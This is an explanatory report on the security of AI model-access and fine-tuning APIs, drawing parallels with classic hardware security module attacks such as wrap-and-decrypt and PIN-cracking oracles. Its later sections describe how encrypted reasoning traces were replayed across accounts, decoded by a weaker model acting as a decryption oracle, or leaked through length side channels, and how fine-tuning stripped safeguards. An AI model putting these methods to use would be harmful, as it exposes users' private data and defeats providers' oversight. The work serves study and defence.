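# Security of fine-tuning and model-access APIs: capability extraction, privilege separation and formal analysis

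## What a model-access API exposes and which rules it must enforce

A model-access API is the set of calls through which a customer uses, measures or retrains an AI model that stays on its provider's servers. (An API, or application programming interface, is a fixed list of requests that one program may send to another.) OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies sell access to their strongest language models this way. The customer's program sends text and receives the model's reply, and the customer pays by the amount of text. Because the model stays on the provider's servers, the provider can monitor how people use it and can withhold the numbers that make up the model, the reasoning it produces before an answer, and certain dangerous skills.

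API calls that are harmless individually can together give a user something the provider meant to withhold. Hardware security modules, the tamper-resistant devices that protect cryptographic keys, had the same problem earlier, and researchers responded with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for checking every sequence of commands an attacker might try. How far that work applies to AI depends on what an AI API's calls do and which rules the provider needs them to follow.

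### Inside a language model service

A language model consists mostly of its weights, a very large collection of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. According to a 2024 report on protecting weights by RAND, an American research organisation, the most capable models take up terabytes, and a thief with the weights can skip the cost of training and run the model with nobody watching. Training cost a reported $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens.

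Tokens are the pieces of words in which a model reads and writes; three English words make about four of them. To continue a text, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The service draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. Running a finished model this way, with its weights fixed, is called inference. Interfaces that report probabilities usually report their logarithms. The difference between two log probabilities equals the difference between the two logits, because the sum in the denominator cancels, so a customer who sees the log probabilities knows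 the logits up to an additive constant.

Users cannot see some of the text that a model processes, such as system prompts and reasoning traces. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the provider, or a developer building on the model, places before the user's words. A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that many recent models write before they answer. According to OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, a trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Customers pay for these tokens and can see how many there were, but cannot read them. When OpenAI does not store the conversation, its API sends the encrypted trace to the customer's program, which returns it with the next call so that the model can continue its earlier reasoning.

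Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a chosen dataset. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts a process as fine-tuning only if it updates the model's parameters, which excludes prompting. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Another method uses fewer resources by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leaving the original weights unchanged. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a widely used version of this method, a weight matrix *W* becomes *W + BA*, and training changes only the two thin matrices *B* and *A*. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 16, this means training 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. A provider can keep one copy of the base model and a small adapter for each customer.

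### What each call does

The table follows OpenAI's November 2026 documentation. The entries on text, probabilities and tools come from *Create chat completion*, and those on training come from *Create fine-tuning job* and *Jobs*. The upload step comes from Microsoft's *Create a fine-tuning job*, which documents the same call on Microsoft's cloud.

| Call | Reads | Changes | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
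| Generate text | The conversation, with any system prompt and earlier reasoning; settings for length and randomness | No weights; the provider may store the exchange | Text, the reason it stopped, and token counts, including hidden reasoning tokens |
| Return token probabilities | The same, plus an optional bias of −100 to 100 on the logits of chosen tokens | No weights; the bias lasts for one request | The log probability of each output token and of up to 20 likely candidates at each position |
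| Upload training data | A file of examples | Adds the file to the customer's storage | A file identifier |
| Start a fine-tuning job | The training file, an optional validation file, the name of a base model, training settings | Creates a new model beside the base model | The job's status and, once it finishes, the new model's name |
| Read the loss | Records of the job's checkpoints (intermediate versions of the model) | Nothing | Loss and token accuracy on the training and validation data |
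| Query the tuned model | The conversation and the tuned model | No weights | The same kinds of output as text generation |
| Call a tool | The conversation and a description of each available tool | Whatever the tool can change, such as a file or a database | The tool's name and inputs; the developer's program runs the tool and sends back the result |

Support varies by model, and OpenAI warns that newer reasoning models differ most. Where a provider has disabled token probabilities, the fine-tuning loss can still reveal information about them. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the loss is the average of −log *p* over the tokens the model should have produced, so a customer who can read it learns the average log probability of those tokens.

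Researchers studying attacks used to assume that an attacker either held the weights (white-box access) or could only send and receive text (black-box access). In *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023) pointed out that real interfaces fall in between, and called this gray-box access. They tested fine-tuning, function calling (a form of tool use) and document retrieval, all then new to GPT-4, and found a weakness in each. Usage of these labels varies, and Li and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who uploads training data and observes the tuned model's output.

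A training interface can also expose individual training steps rather than only whole jobs. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* lets customers supply their own loss function and run the training loop themselves. Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient* describes one call that computes gradients, which give the direction to adjust each weight so that the loss falls, and another that applies them. RAND would give only trusted researchers access to an interface that passes gradients. Thinking Machines can sell these calls because Tinker works on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can already obtain. Tinker also lets customers download the weights they train. Offering the same calls on a model with secret weights would need a separate security argument.

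OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning. Under its published schedule, organisations new to fine-tuning lost the ability to start jobs on 7 May 2026, those that had not queried a tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July, and the remaining customers lose it on 6 January 2027. Existing tuned models run until OpenAI retires their base model. For GPT-4.1 mini, the model in OpenAI's sample call, that date is 14 January 2027.

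### The rules a provider wants kept

Five rules cover what providers try to protect. Each has to hold over any sequence of calls, from any number of accounts.

1. The weights stay secret. RAND notes that every answer bears some information about the weights behind it, so a workable version of this rule must say how much a customer may learn.
2. Hidden text stays hidden. This covers reasoning traces and also system prompts, which RAND advises changing from time to time and whenever one leaks.
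3. Withheld abilities stay withheld. Some are dangerous skills that the model has and refuses to use. Others are skills that the provider sells by the answer and does not want a customer to reproduce in a rival model.
4. Customers stay isolated from one another. Nobody can read or influence another customer's files, conversations or tuned models.
5. Access tiers hold. A tier is a class of customer with its own models, functions and safeguards. OpenAI's retirement notice for a cybersecurity model directs its users to "the most capable cyber model available to you", so the replacement depends on who is asking.

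The rule about abilities is the hardest to state exactly. A weight or a reasoning trace is a definite piece of data, so one can ask whether a customer has it. The ability to write an exploit doesn't correspond to any single string inside the model, so a provider can only test for it, using tasks that may miss something.

An attacker can break that rule in two ways, and "capability extraction" covers both. The first is distillation, in which the customer collects the model's answers and trains another model, the student, to imitate them. RAND observes that this avoids the difficulty of recovering huge numbers of weights. RAND uses "model extraction" for a different attack, inferring the weights themselves. The second way is to remove a safeguard that holds back an ability the provider's model already has. Fine-tuning can do this, and in the GPT-4 test by Pelrine and colleagues as few as 15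 harmful examples were enough.

A provider that notices a release can undo it by deleting the tuned model and closing the account, because the ability never left its servers. If it notices copying, it can refuse further answers, but the student model is already on someone else's machine. Copying tends to take many queries, and RAND recommends watching for anomalous numbers of them, but one small training job doesn't produce that warning sign.

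### Logical attacks and their neighbours

A logical attack uses only valid calls, in a sequence or combination that the designer did not foresee. The cryptographer Matthew Green describes one in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026). He took a block of encrypted reasoning from a session under one account and replayed it unmodified in a session under another, with no visible error. Altering a block always produced an error. The services checked whether a block had been changed, but they accepted an unchanged block from the wrong account.

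An oracle is a service that answers an attacker's chosen questions about a secret, even unintentionally. A login page that reports "no such user" for some names and "wrong password" for others is an oracle because it reveals which accounts exist. A confused deputy is a component that a less privileged caller tricks into using its authority on the caller's behalf. Pelrine and colleagues got GPT-4 assistants to execute arbitrary function calls, so a user could use the assistant's access to a developer's functions. The usual defence is privilege separation, which divides powers among users, models, sessions or parts of a prompt so that one cannot use the powers of another. For example, an interface can give the public text but give gradients only to trusted researchers.

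RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways of stealing model weights, in nine categories. Most involve unauthorized access, through unpatched software, stolen credentials, a compromised supplier, a planted device or a bribed employee. Only model extraction and model distillation work by collecting answers to queries. The experts' views on extraction ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible", and RAND left the wider misuse of legitimate APIs outside its scope. Its list is a good guide to preventing intrusion but covers little of what a paying customer can do.

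A logical attack would succeed even with perfect passwords, patched servers and a model that judged each request correctly on its own. Stolen passwords and jailbreaks resemble logical attacks but exploit different failures. Someone with a stolen password may send only valid calls, but the failure is in how the service identifies its customers. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse. When a single prompt is enough, the fault is in the model's learned behaviour or in the filter around it.

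MathGPT is a borderline case. This application used GPT-3 to turn users' questions into Python code, which it then ran. RAND describes how an attacker got GPT-3 to write code that gave access to the application's environment variables, where programs often keep passwords and keys. The attacker used the ordinary question box, and GPT-3 served as a confused deputy. But the attack achieved what an intruder seeks, hostile code running on a server, and RAND classes it as prompt-triggered code execution. It probably belongs with the logical attacks until the code runs, because the fix is privilege separation, which here means running generated code somewhere that holds no secrets.

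To guard against insider theft, RAND recommends that even authorised staff reach the weights only through a restricted interface, but it warns that the interface can leak. A function that returns the weight at a given position would expose all the weights if someone called it in a loop. Code that runs the model with a loss function chosen by the caller and returns the loss can also reveal the weights. For public use, RAND accepts an interface that takes in text and returns tokens or logits. However, its appendix cites Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who recovered the embedding matrices (the tables that link tokens to the model's internal numbers) of several OpenAI models through typical API access.

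Output quotas that apply to each account separately are vulnerable to collusion. One of RAND's suggestions is to allow each approved researcher a gigabyte of output a month and cap the number of accounts at, for example, 50. One researcher would need about 83 years to extract a one-terabyte model, but all 50 together would need 20 months. RAND also advises assuming that the useful content of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the file, since compressed copies still perform well and a portion may be enough. At a tenth of the size, the 50 accounts would need only two months. RAND separately suggests limiting total output to less than 1 percent of the weights a year, which would stop them if the server counted all accounts' output together.

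## How valid commands defeat a hardware security module

A hardware security module (HSM) guards secret keys and uses them only in response to a fixed set of commands. Cash machines brought these devices into wide commercial use. In the 1970s IBM developed a system in which a bank computed each customer's PIN by encrypting the account number with a secret key, the PIN derivation key. Anyone with that key could compute every customer's PIN, so banks had to keep it from their own programmers as well as from thieves. An HSM can enforce rules such as letting the bank's computers verify an incoming PIN but not generate PINs for new accounts (Anderson, Bond and colleagues, 2005, *Cryptographic processors*).

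By 2000 the best HSM casings were very strong. The IBM 4758 surrounded its circuits with a fine sensing mesh and erased its keys if anyone cut through. Ross Anderson's group at Cambridge questioned the designer for a day and found no practical way to break in. But an HSM takes commands from an ordinary computer, and in *The Correctness of Crypto Transaction Sets*, a talk from April 2000, Anderson advised assuming that an attacker controls this computer at least some of the time. The attacker can then send any everyday command, in any order, and if some sequence reveals a key, can get it without breaking the casing.

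Steel's *Analysis of Security APIs FAQ* reserves the term "security API" for an interface that enforces certain rules no matter which commands it receives, in what order, or with what inputs. This is hard with a large command set. The Visa Security Module, which many banks used to protect PINs travelling between them, had about 60 commands, and the standard software for the IBM 4758 had about 150. IBM described its set as comprehensive, which made Anderson uneasy because the reason to buy such a device is that it cannot do certain things.

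Commands also accumulate because customers ask for them. One bank wanted to lengthen its account numbers without changing anyone's PIN, so it asked Anderson, who had designed its security module, for a command that took an old account number, a new one and a PIN, and returned the difference between the two PINs. He supplied it and told the bank to remove it after the conversion, but the bank left it in place. About a year and a half later, one of the bank's programmers told his boss that he could enter his own account number and PIN with the managing director's account number, and work out the director's PIN from the difference.

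### Valid commands in an unexpected order

Shortly after his talk, Anderson found an attack that worked on many of the security modules banks had used in the 1980s. When a bank installed a cash machine, it needed to give the machine a secret key, called the terminal master key, without letting any one employee learn it. One command therefore made the HSM generate two key shares, print them for two people to carry to the machine, and give the bank's computer an encrypted copy of each. A second command took two encrypted shares, combined them inside the HSM and returned the resulting key, also encrypted.

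The HSM combined the shares by exclusive-or (XOR), which compares two strings of bits and writes 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. Any string combined with itself gives only zeros. A programmer could therefore submit the same encrypted share twice:

$$K_1 \oplus K_1 = 0$$

The HSM then held a terminal master key whose bits were all zero, so the programmer knew the key. Another ordinary command encrypted the PIN derivation key under a terminal master key so that cash machines could check PINs while the network was down. The programmer ran that command with the all-zero key, decrypted the result on his own computer and could then compute any customer's PIN.

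Mike Bond, also at Cambridge, went on to find flaws in the IBM 4758. Bond and Anderson (2001), in *API-Level Attacks on Embedded Systems*, described the general method as "presenting valid commands to the security processor, but in an unexpected sequence". Their second attack on the Visa module relied on its system of key types. The module stored each type of key under its own master key, so that a command expecting one type would reject another. But it had only nine types, and it treated PIN derivation keys and terminal master keys as the same one. Two commands were enough to exploit this:

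1. The programmer enters a customer's account number through a command meant for communications keys. The module returns the number encrypted, as if it were such a key.
2. The programmer asks the module to re-encrypt this "communications key" under a terminal master key, as it would before sending one to a cash machine, but supplies the PIN derivation key instead. The module returns the account number encrypted under the PIN derivation key, and that is the customer's PIN.

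People found the all-zero key attack by reading specifications, which is how Lin (2005), in *Automated analysis of security APIs*, says the first attacks of this kind were found. Bond and Anderson, however, found the type-confusion attack with a program that traced how commands could turn one type of key or data into another, an early case of automated checking.

### Wrap and decrypt

The best-known attack concerns PKCS #11, a standard interface that lets the same application work with key-storage devices from different makers. A program using such a device refers to each key by a label, called a handle, rather than using the key directly. Each handle has attributes that list what the key may be used for, such as encrypting data, decrypting data or wrapping other keys. Wrapping a key means encrypting it under a second key so that it can safely leave the device for storage or transfer to another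 device. A key marked "sensitive" must never leave the device unencrypted, and one marked "unextractable" must not leave even when wrapped.

These protections have to hold against someone who is already logged in. The password for the device often passes through the operating system of the computer, where malicious software can copy it. Clulow (2003), in *On the Security of PKCS #11*, showed how such an attacker could obtain a sensitive key. Centenaro and Focardi, in *Fixing PKCS#11 by key-diversification*, reduce the attack to three calls:

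1. The attacker tells the device to generate a new key *K* and gives it two attributes, wrap and decrypt. The attacker has a handle for *K* but doesn't know its value.
2. The attacker tells the device to wrap the target key under *K*. The device returns the encrypted block *T = e<sub>K</sub>(K<sub>target</sub>)*, which is useless to anyone without *K*.
3. The attacker sends *T* back as if it were ordinary encrypted data and asks the device to decrypt it with *K*. The device computes *d<sub>K</sub>(T) = K<sub>target</sub>* and returns the target key in clear.

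Each call is legitimate on its own. Wrapping is how keys are supposed to leave the device, and decrypting data is one of the device's main uses. In the third call, the device cannot distinguish the wrapped key from ordinary encrypted data. The attack works only on keys that the device is allowed to export, so a key marked unextractable is safe from it. Clulow found other attacks that defeated that protection too, using commands that derive new keys from old ones.

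The missing rule is that no key may have both the wrap role and the decrypt role. Ca’ Foscari's *Attacking and fixing PKCS#11* (2016), a set of lecture slides, shows two ways around a check that only refuses requests to give a key both attributes at once. First, an attacker can create *K* as a wrapping key, wrap the target, then switch off the wrap attribute and switch on decrypt. Making attributes "sticky", so that nobody can switch them off once they are on, prevents this. Second, the attacker can import the same key twice, with wrap allowed on one copy and decrypt on the other. This works because a wrapped key in PKCS #11 carries no record of its role, so the person importing it chooses its attributes, and the device has no record that the two resulting handles refer to the same key. The rule therefore has to cover every copy of a key, including copies that have left the device and come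 back.

Ca' Foscari lists attacks on 10 of 18 commercial tokens and smartcards. According to the slides, most real tokens were either vulnerable or had lost the functions for wrapping and unwrapping keys.

### Finding a PIN with yes-or-no questions

The attacks described so far extract a whole secret at once. In *Decimalisation table attacks for PIN cracking*, Bond and Zieliński (2003) instead used an HSM as an oracle, working out a PIN from answers that each revealed a little about it.

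An HSM that follows IBM's method encrypts the account number with the PIN derivation key and keeps the first four hexadecimal digits of the result. These can include the letters A to F, but a cash machine has no letter keys, so the HSM uses a decimalisation table to convert each hexadecimal digit to a decimal one. The usual table leaves 0 to 9 unchanged and maps A to F to 0 to 5, in order. An encrypted account number that begins 3F7C therefore gives the PIN 3572.

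To check a PIN, the bank's computer sends the HSM the account number, an encrypted trial PIN and the decimalisation table, and the HSM returns yes or no. Many HSMs did not treat the table as sensitive and accepted any table the caller supplied. A dishonest programmer could send one that turned 7 into 1 and every other digit into 0. Under that table, any PIN without a 7 becomes 0000, so a trial PIN of 0000 succeeds only if the real PIN contains no 7. Of the 10,000 possible PINs, a yes rules out the 3,439 that contain a 7, and a no rules out the other 6,561.

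Bond and Zieliński wrote an algorithm that picks each table and trial PIN to split the remaining candidates as evenly as possible. Their sample run found the PIN 3491 in 13 queries:

| Query | What the attacker learns | PINs left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It contains no 0 or 6 | 4,096 |
| 2 | It contains a 1 | 1,695 |
| 3 | At least one digit is outside the range 1 to 5 | 1,326 |
| 4 | It contains no 7 | 736 |
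| 5 | It contains no 8 | 302 |
| 6 | It contains no 2 | 194 |
| 7 | It contains a 3 | 84 |
| 8 | It contains a 4 or a 5 | 48 |
| 9 | It contains a 4 | 24 |
| 10 | The 1 is in last place | 6 |
| 11 | The 3 is not in third place | 4 |
| 12 | The 3 is not in second place | 2 |
| 13 | The 4 is not in third place | 1 |

After nine queries the attacker knows that the digits are 1, 3, 4 and 9, which have 24 possible orders. The last four queries determine the order. Across all 10,000 PINs the algorithm needed 15 queries on average and 24 at worst, while ordinary guessing takes about 5,000 on average. An HSM of the time could check perhaps 60 trial PINs a second on top of its normal work, so a programmer could get about 7,000 PINs in a half-hour lunch break, compared with 24 by guessing. At a withdrawal limit of £300 a card, that raised the possible theft from £7,200 to £2.1 million.

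The attack needs fewer queries than ordinary guessing because each answer reveals more. Identifying one of 10,000 equally likely PINs takes log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3, bits of information, and a yes-or-no answer can supply at most one bit. An ordinary guess is almost certain to be wrong, so its answer supplies only about 0.0015 bits on average, while the first query in the sample run supplies about 0.98. An average of 15 queries is therefore close to the minimum for any method that uses yes-or-no answers.

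The HSM takes the trial PIN in encrypted form, and a programmer may have no way to encrypt one. Bond and Zieliński designed a version that needs only a customer's correct PIN, intercepted in encrypted form on its way from a cash machine. It uses the offset, the difference between the new PIN and the computed one, which the bank stores when a customer changes PIN. Suppose the PIN is 1583 and the offset is zero. The attacker changes the table so that 8 becomes 9. The HSM now computes 1593 and rejects the customer's correct PIN, so that PIN must contain an 8. The attacker then tries adding 1 through the offset at each position in turn. The check succeeds again only when the change is in the third position, so the 8 is the third digit. This version takes 16.5 queries on average.

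Monitoring would probably miss the attack. If the bank raises an alarm after three failed checks in a row, the attacker can avoid it by sending queries just before the customer's own transactions, because each correct PIN the customer enters resets the count. Bond and Zieliński extracted PINs from a real IBM 4758, and the published specification of the Visa module was vulnerable to the same attack.

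Criminals have used attacks on HSM interfaces for large-scale cash-machine fraud, according to Steel. In April 2009 the payment card industry's HSM standard began requiring that devices not output unencrypted PINs or other sensitive information in response to unexpected command sequences or wrong parameters.

### Four faults and their repairs

Four faults recur in these cases. Each has a standard repair, and each repair makes the device less compatible with older equipment and software.

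| Fault | Example | Standard repair | Cost in compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting roles | One key wraps other keys and also decrypts data | Give each key one permanent role | Programs that use a key for both purposes stop working |
| Type confusion | The HSM accepts a PIN derivation key as a terminal master key | Give every kind of key its own type, enforced by encryption | Keys from older systems need conversion |
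| Missing binding to context | A wrapped key returns to the device with a different role | Authenticate the key together with its role | Devices that follow the standard format cannot exchange keys with the repaired one |
| Answers that leak a little each time | PIN checks with chosen tables narrow down the PIN | Restrict the inputs a caller may choose | Banks with their own tables must change their software |

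These costs are high because the equipment is widespread and lasts for decades. Bond and Anderson counted more than 600,000 cash machines in 2001, made by over a dozen manufacturers and run by perhaps 20,000 banks. Anderson later wrote in *Security Engineering* that IBM's successor to the 4758 was not hugely changed, apart from fixes for some of the bugs his group had found.

A device can keep a key's conflicting roles separate within the PKCS #11 standard. *A Provably Secure PKCS#11 Configuration Without Authenticated Attributes* (Stanley-Oakes, 2018) analyses a design that does this, called the Secure Templates Patch. A newly generated key may either encrypt and decrypt data or wrap and unwrap keys. An imported key may encrypt and unwrap but not decrypt or wrap, so importing a key twice no longer helps the attacker. The drawback is that a device cannot decrypt data with an imported key,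 which is a common reason for sending it one.

Small additions can undo the separation. Caml Crush, a software filter that enforces the patch by blocking dangerous calls, also let users compute message authentication codes (MACs), short tags used to detect changes to a message. A user could generate an encryption key, wrap it and import it again as a MAC key, so that the same key served both purposes. Stanley-Oakes showed that an encryption scheme and a MAC scheme can each be secure alone but completely insecure when they share a key. The original patch also let an attacker encrypt a key of his own choosing as if it were data, then import the result as a wrapped key. The device would then protect data with a key the attacker knew. Stanley-Oakes proved a version of the patch secure, provided nobody can encrypt keys as data.

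**Type confusion.** IBM gave the 4758 many more key types than the Visa module had. It mixed a description of each key's type into the master key that encrypted it, so that a key presented as the wrong type would not decrypt properly. But the 4758 also had to accept keys from older systems, and IBM provided a way to change a key's type on import by altering the key that protected it in transit. This transit key arrived in shares carried by different people. Bond and Anderson noticed that any one of these people could alter a share and so change the type of the imported keys. IBM suggested testing keys on arrival. Bond and Anderson replied that the last person to enter a share could make both a correct key and an altered one, submit the correct one for testing and keep the altered one for the attack.

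**Missing binding to context.** If a wrapped key isn't bound to its attributes, an attacker can re-import it in a new role. The usual repair is to compute a MAC over the key and its attributes, and to refuse any import where the tag doesn't match. A MAC over the key alone would reveal tampering with the key but wouldn't prevent this change of role. Similarly, the encrypted reasoning that Matthew Green replayed was intact but in the wrong account. The parts of a key also need to be bound to each other. A double-length DES key has two 56-bit halves, and under PKCS #11 an attacker could export it, re-import each half as a separate short key and search for the two independently. That takes two searches of 2<sup>56</sup> possibilities instead of one of 2<sup>112</sup>.

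PKCS #11 defines a wrapped key as only the encrypted key value, so a device that adds a tag breaks the standard. Stanley-Oakes notes that such a device can no longer exchange keys with devices that follow the standard. Clulow thought that correcting the flawed design might require giving up backwards compatibility. The tag also works only if the key used to make it stays secret. Caml Crush offered this repair but kept its MAC key unencrypted in a configuration file, so an attacker who read the file could forge tags and use wrap-and-decrypt as before.

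An HSM that checks PINs has to reveal some information, since even a correct "no" rules out one candidate. The designer can only limit how much each answer reveals and how many answers a caller gets. Some PIN methods work only with the usual decimalisation table, and for those the HSM can refuse any other. Banks with their own tables are harder to protect. Bond and Zieliński considered having the HSM check that a table can still produce as many different digits as possible. This would block the tables full of zeros and ones, but not the version of the attack that uses offsets, which makes only a small change to the genuine table. Full protection means authenticating each table cryptographically so that the HSM accepts only approved ones, and they expected this to be hard to combine with existing mainframe software.

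For the long term, they preferred to drop decimalisation tables and store randomly chosen PINs, encrypted, in an online database, as some banks already did. IBM had derived PINs from account numbers so that a cash machine could check them without connecting to the bank. A bank that moved its PINs to a database would lose this offline checking.

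## How encrypted reasoning leaked between models

The provider encrypts a model's reasoning trace, gives it to the customer and accepts it back later, much as an HSM exports a wrapped key and re-imports it. Both designs can fail in the same way, because an encrypted item that carries no record of where it belongs will also work in places its owner never intended. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., August 2026) showed that customers of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could take an encrypted trace from a well-guarded model and get a cheaper model from the same company to write it out in plain text.

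### Why customers hold traces they cannot read

OpenAI began hiding reasoning traces in September 2024, when it released o1-preview. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the trace, according to PC Gamer's *'Please halt this activity'*. A model that reasons in text may break the company's content rules, so a public trace would need filtering. A hidden trace can stay unfiltered for OpenAI's developers to inspect, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning*.

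A trace can contain material that the answer leaves out. Developers train models to keep harmful information out of their answers, but they hesitate to train on the reasoning because that could make it less useful for monitoring. Panfilov and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 a reworded question about car theft. The answer contained only harmless advice to carmakers, but the trace they recovered discussed the weaknesses that thieves exploit, so a filter that checked only answers would have missed that discussion. Traces are also especially valuable for training a rival model, according to OpenAI's November 2026 post *Combatting adversarial distillation*.

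Providers still send these traces to customers in encrypted form because a language model keeps no state between calls. Providers could store the traces instead, but storage costs money, and some customers choose a mode in which the provider retains nothing.

None of the three companies had published the details of its encryption by July 2026. From the structure of the blocks, Matthew Green and later Panfilov and colleagues inferred a standard technique called authenticated encryption with associated data (AEAD). It works with a secret key *K* that only the provider holds:

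$$\mathrm{Enc}_K(N, A, P) = (C, T) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Dec}_K(N, A, C, T) = P \ \text{or}\ \text{reject}$$

*P* is the trace and *C* is its encrypted form. *N* is a nonce, a number that the provider must never use twice with the same key. *A* is the associated data, which is sent unencrypted. *T* is a tag computed over everything else. If anyone changes *C*, *N* or *A*, the tag no longer matches and the server rejects the block.

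AEAD prevents anyone without the key from learning anything about the trace except its length, and from altering a block or making a new one that the server will accept. It doesn't prevent replay, in which someone submits a genuine block a second time or in a different place. The designer has to prevent that by putting the right information into *A*. For example, if *A* contains the number of the account that received the block, and the server checks it against the account that sends the block back, a block issued to account 17 fails when account 18 submits it. If *A* contains only a version number, any account can submit the block successfully. AEAD also cannot control what happens to the trace after the server decrypts it.

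The blocks that Panfilov and colleagues examined had headers that could include a model name, block type, version and key identifier, depending on the provider. The researchers saw no reason why the companies had not added a user or conversation identifier.

### Green's tests

Green came across the blocks in May 2026 while setting up an AI agent, when the software reported an error about a signature in a "thinking" block. He then spent a weekend testing what the servers would accept, as he reports in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*. Besides the replay between accounts, he found that blocks worked out of order within a session and in new sessions. OpenAI's blocks also worked across different models, while Claude models were more restrictive.

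Green concluded that each provider was probably using one global key for every customer's reasoning. This matters most to customers who pay for zero retention, since a single key would decrypt all of their traces. A shared key also uses up nonces much faster than a separate key for each account would. Anthropic's nonces were 12 bytes long, which Green thought was probably a bit too short.

A server can accept a block that the model never uses, so Green looked for signs that the contents reached the model. In one test, the model reasoned about a social security number in one session. He replayed the block in a new session under another account, and GPT-5.5 produced the same number, which did not appear in the new conversation before then. But most replays had no visible effect. When he told the model in the first session to keep the information from the user, it mostly did so in later sessions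 too. He had shown that reasoning could move between accounts but had no reliable way to read it.

Green also found that the length of a trace can reveal secret information. Suppose a developer's instructions to a model contain a secret bit and tell the model never to reveal it. An attacker asks the model to do a short calculation if the bit is 0 and a very long one if it is 1, and to give the same visible answer either way. The model doesn't state the bit, but the long calculation produces a longer trace. This increases the size of the encrypted block, the number of reasoning tokens and the response time. Even a user of an ordinary chat window can measure the response time. Green ran 80 trials on an eight-bit secret, ten for each bit, and was able to extract secrets of this kind.

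This resembles the attack on PINs with chosen decimalisation tables, since each query reveals at most one bit and the attacker chooses the question. Better encryption would not prevent it. Green suggested only that models apply a policy check before they reason about a secret, and he noted that the check itself often requires reasoning.

He hoped to extract the providers' own system prompts in the same way, but concluded that neither GPT nor Claude had one when a customer used the API. When he kept asking for them, the models generated plausible but fake ones. Anyone who claims to have recovered hidden text from a language model has to rule out the possibility that the model made it up.

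Green reported the replays and the side channels to both companies. OpenAI said the report could not be reproduced, and he sent his scripts too late to change that assessment. Anthropic saw no security implications in either finding but said it might add a warning to its developer documentation. Green thought Anthropic's decision was fine, given how little harm he had demonstrated, but still advised both companies to stop blocks from working across sessions or accounts.

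### A weaker model as a decryption oracle

Panfilov and colleagues ran their tests in early July 2026. They distinguished three degrees of compatibility, each of which gives an attacker more to work with:

- With session compatibility, a customer can replay a block in a different order or in a different conversation. This lets an attacker invent a conversation around a genuine piece of reasoning.
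- With user compatibility, a customer can replay a block that the provider issued to someone else. Anyone who finds a stranger's blocks can then try to read them.
- With model compatibility, a customer can give one model's block to another model. An attacker can then pick whichever model gives up the contents most easily.

The compatibility tests covered every pairing among six models from each company. A pairing counted as compatible only if the receiving model responded to what the encrypted reasoning block contained.

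| Provider | Which models could use whose blocks, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every Claude model tested could use every other's, except that only Fable 5 could use Fable 5's |
| OpenAI | The three GPT-5.6 models (Sol, Terra and Luna) could use one another's and those of GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini; each of those older models could use only its own |
| Google | All six Gemini models could use one another's |

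The Claude result goes further than Green's in May, when he had trouble moving blocks between Claude models. The Fable 5 exception suggests that Anthropic could already restrict blocks by model, whether or not it did so for security.

Compatibility between models was meant to let a customer start a conversation with an expensive model and continue it with a cheap one, or let the provider re-route a request automatically, without losing the earlier reasoning. But while companies train their strongest models to refuse to disclose their reasoning and may add filters around them, the same companies' cheaper models often have weaker protection.

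The attack takes two API calls. In the first, the attacker asks a strong model an ordinary question and receives the answer along with the encrypted reasoning trace. In the second, the attacker sends the trace to a weaker model from the same company, as though it were that model's own reasoning, and asks for a transcript. The server decrypts the trace as it would in any conversation, and the weaker model copies it into its answer. The weaker model therefore acts as a decryption oracle. It is also a confused deputy, because the attacker exploits its access to reasoning that customers cannot read.

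The researchers chose Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini Robotics 1.6 for this role. In their main test, Haiku output the traces when given a single fixed prompt. Luna, a more capable model, took more work, including several versions of the prompt and repeated attempts. The researchers estimated that decoding 10,000 traces with Haiku would cost about $720.

The strong model receives only the first request, which may look innocent. If the attacker found the block in someone else's published log, the attacker sends the strong model nothing. A provider that monitors only its best model for suspicious questions would therefore miss the attack.

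### How faithful the recovered text is

The researchers had no original traces to compare with the recovered ones, so they compared lengths. They gave each model 120 programming problems from the contest site Codeforces and recorded how many reasoning tokens the API reported for each answer. They then recovered each trace, sent it back as ordinary input to the model that had produced it, and recorded the API's token count.

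In a companion post for the security company Snyk, Panfilov and colleagues report that the median ratio of the two counts was 1.00 for all three providers. Between 82 and 89 percent of the traces came back within 5 percent of their original length. Results clustered at the 12,000-token generation limit, so the match may not hold for longer traces.

A weaker model could pass this test by rephrasing every sentence without changing its length, so equal length doesn't prove that the wording is the same. The comparison also assumes that the reported token counts are exact, which the researchers thought reasonable because customers pay by them. It is less likely that the weaker model invented the text entirely, since it would have had no way to match the length of trace after trace. The recovered traces were also about five times as long as the summaries that the provider shows to customers, so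 the model was not simply repeating those.

Better evidence comes from a separate experiment in which the researchers decoded blocks from other people's published sessions. They recovered 704 private items, such as passwords and addresses, from real users' sessions. Of these, 640 also appeared in the visible conversation and 64 did not. If the weaker model received only the encrypted block, as the described procedure implies, it could hardly have guessed the 640 matching items. The other 64 are harder to interpret. The researchers suggest that some came from the model's stored memory of the user, and that others remained in the block after the user had deleted them from the visible text. The decoding model may also have made some up.

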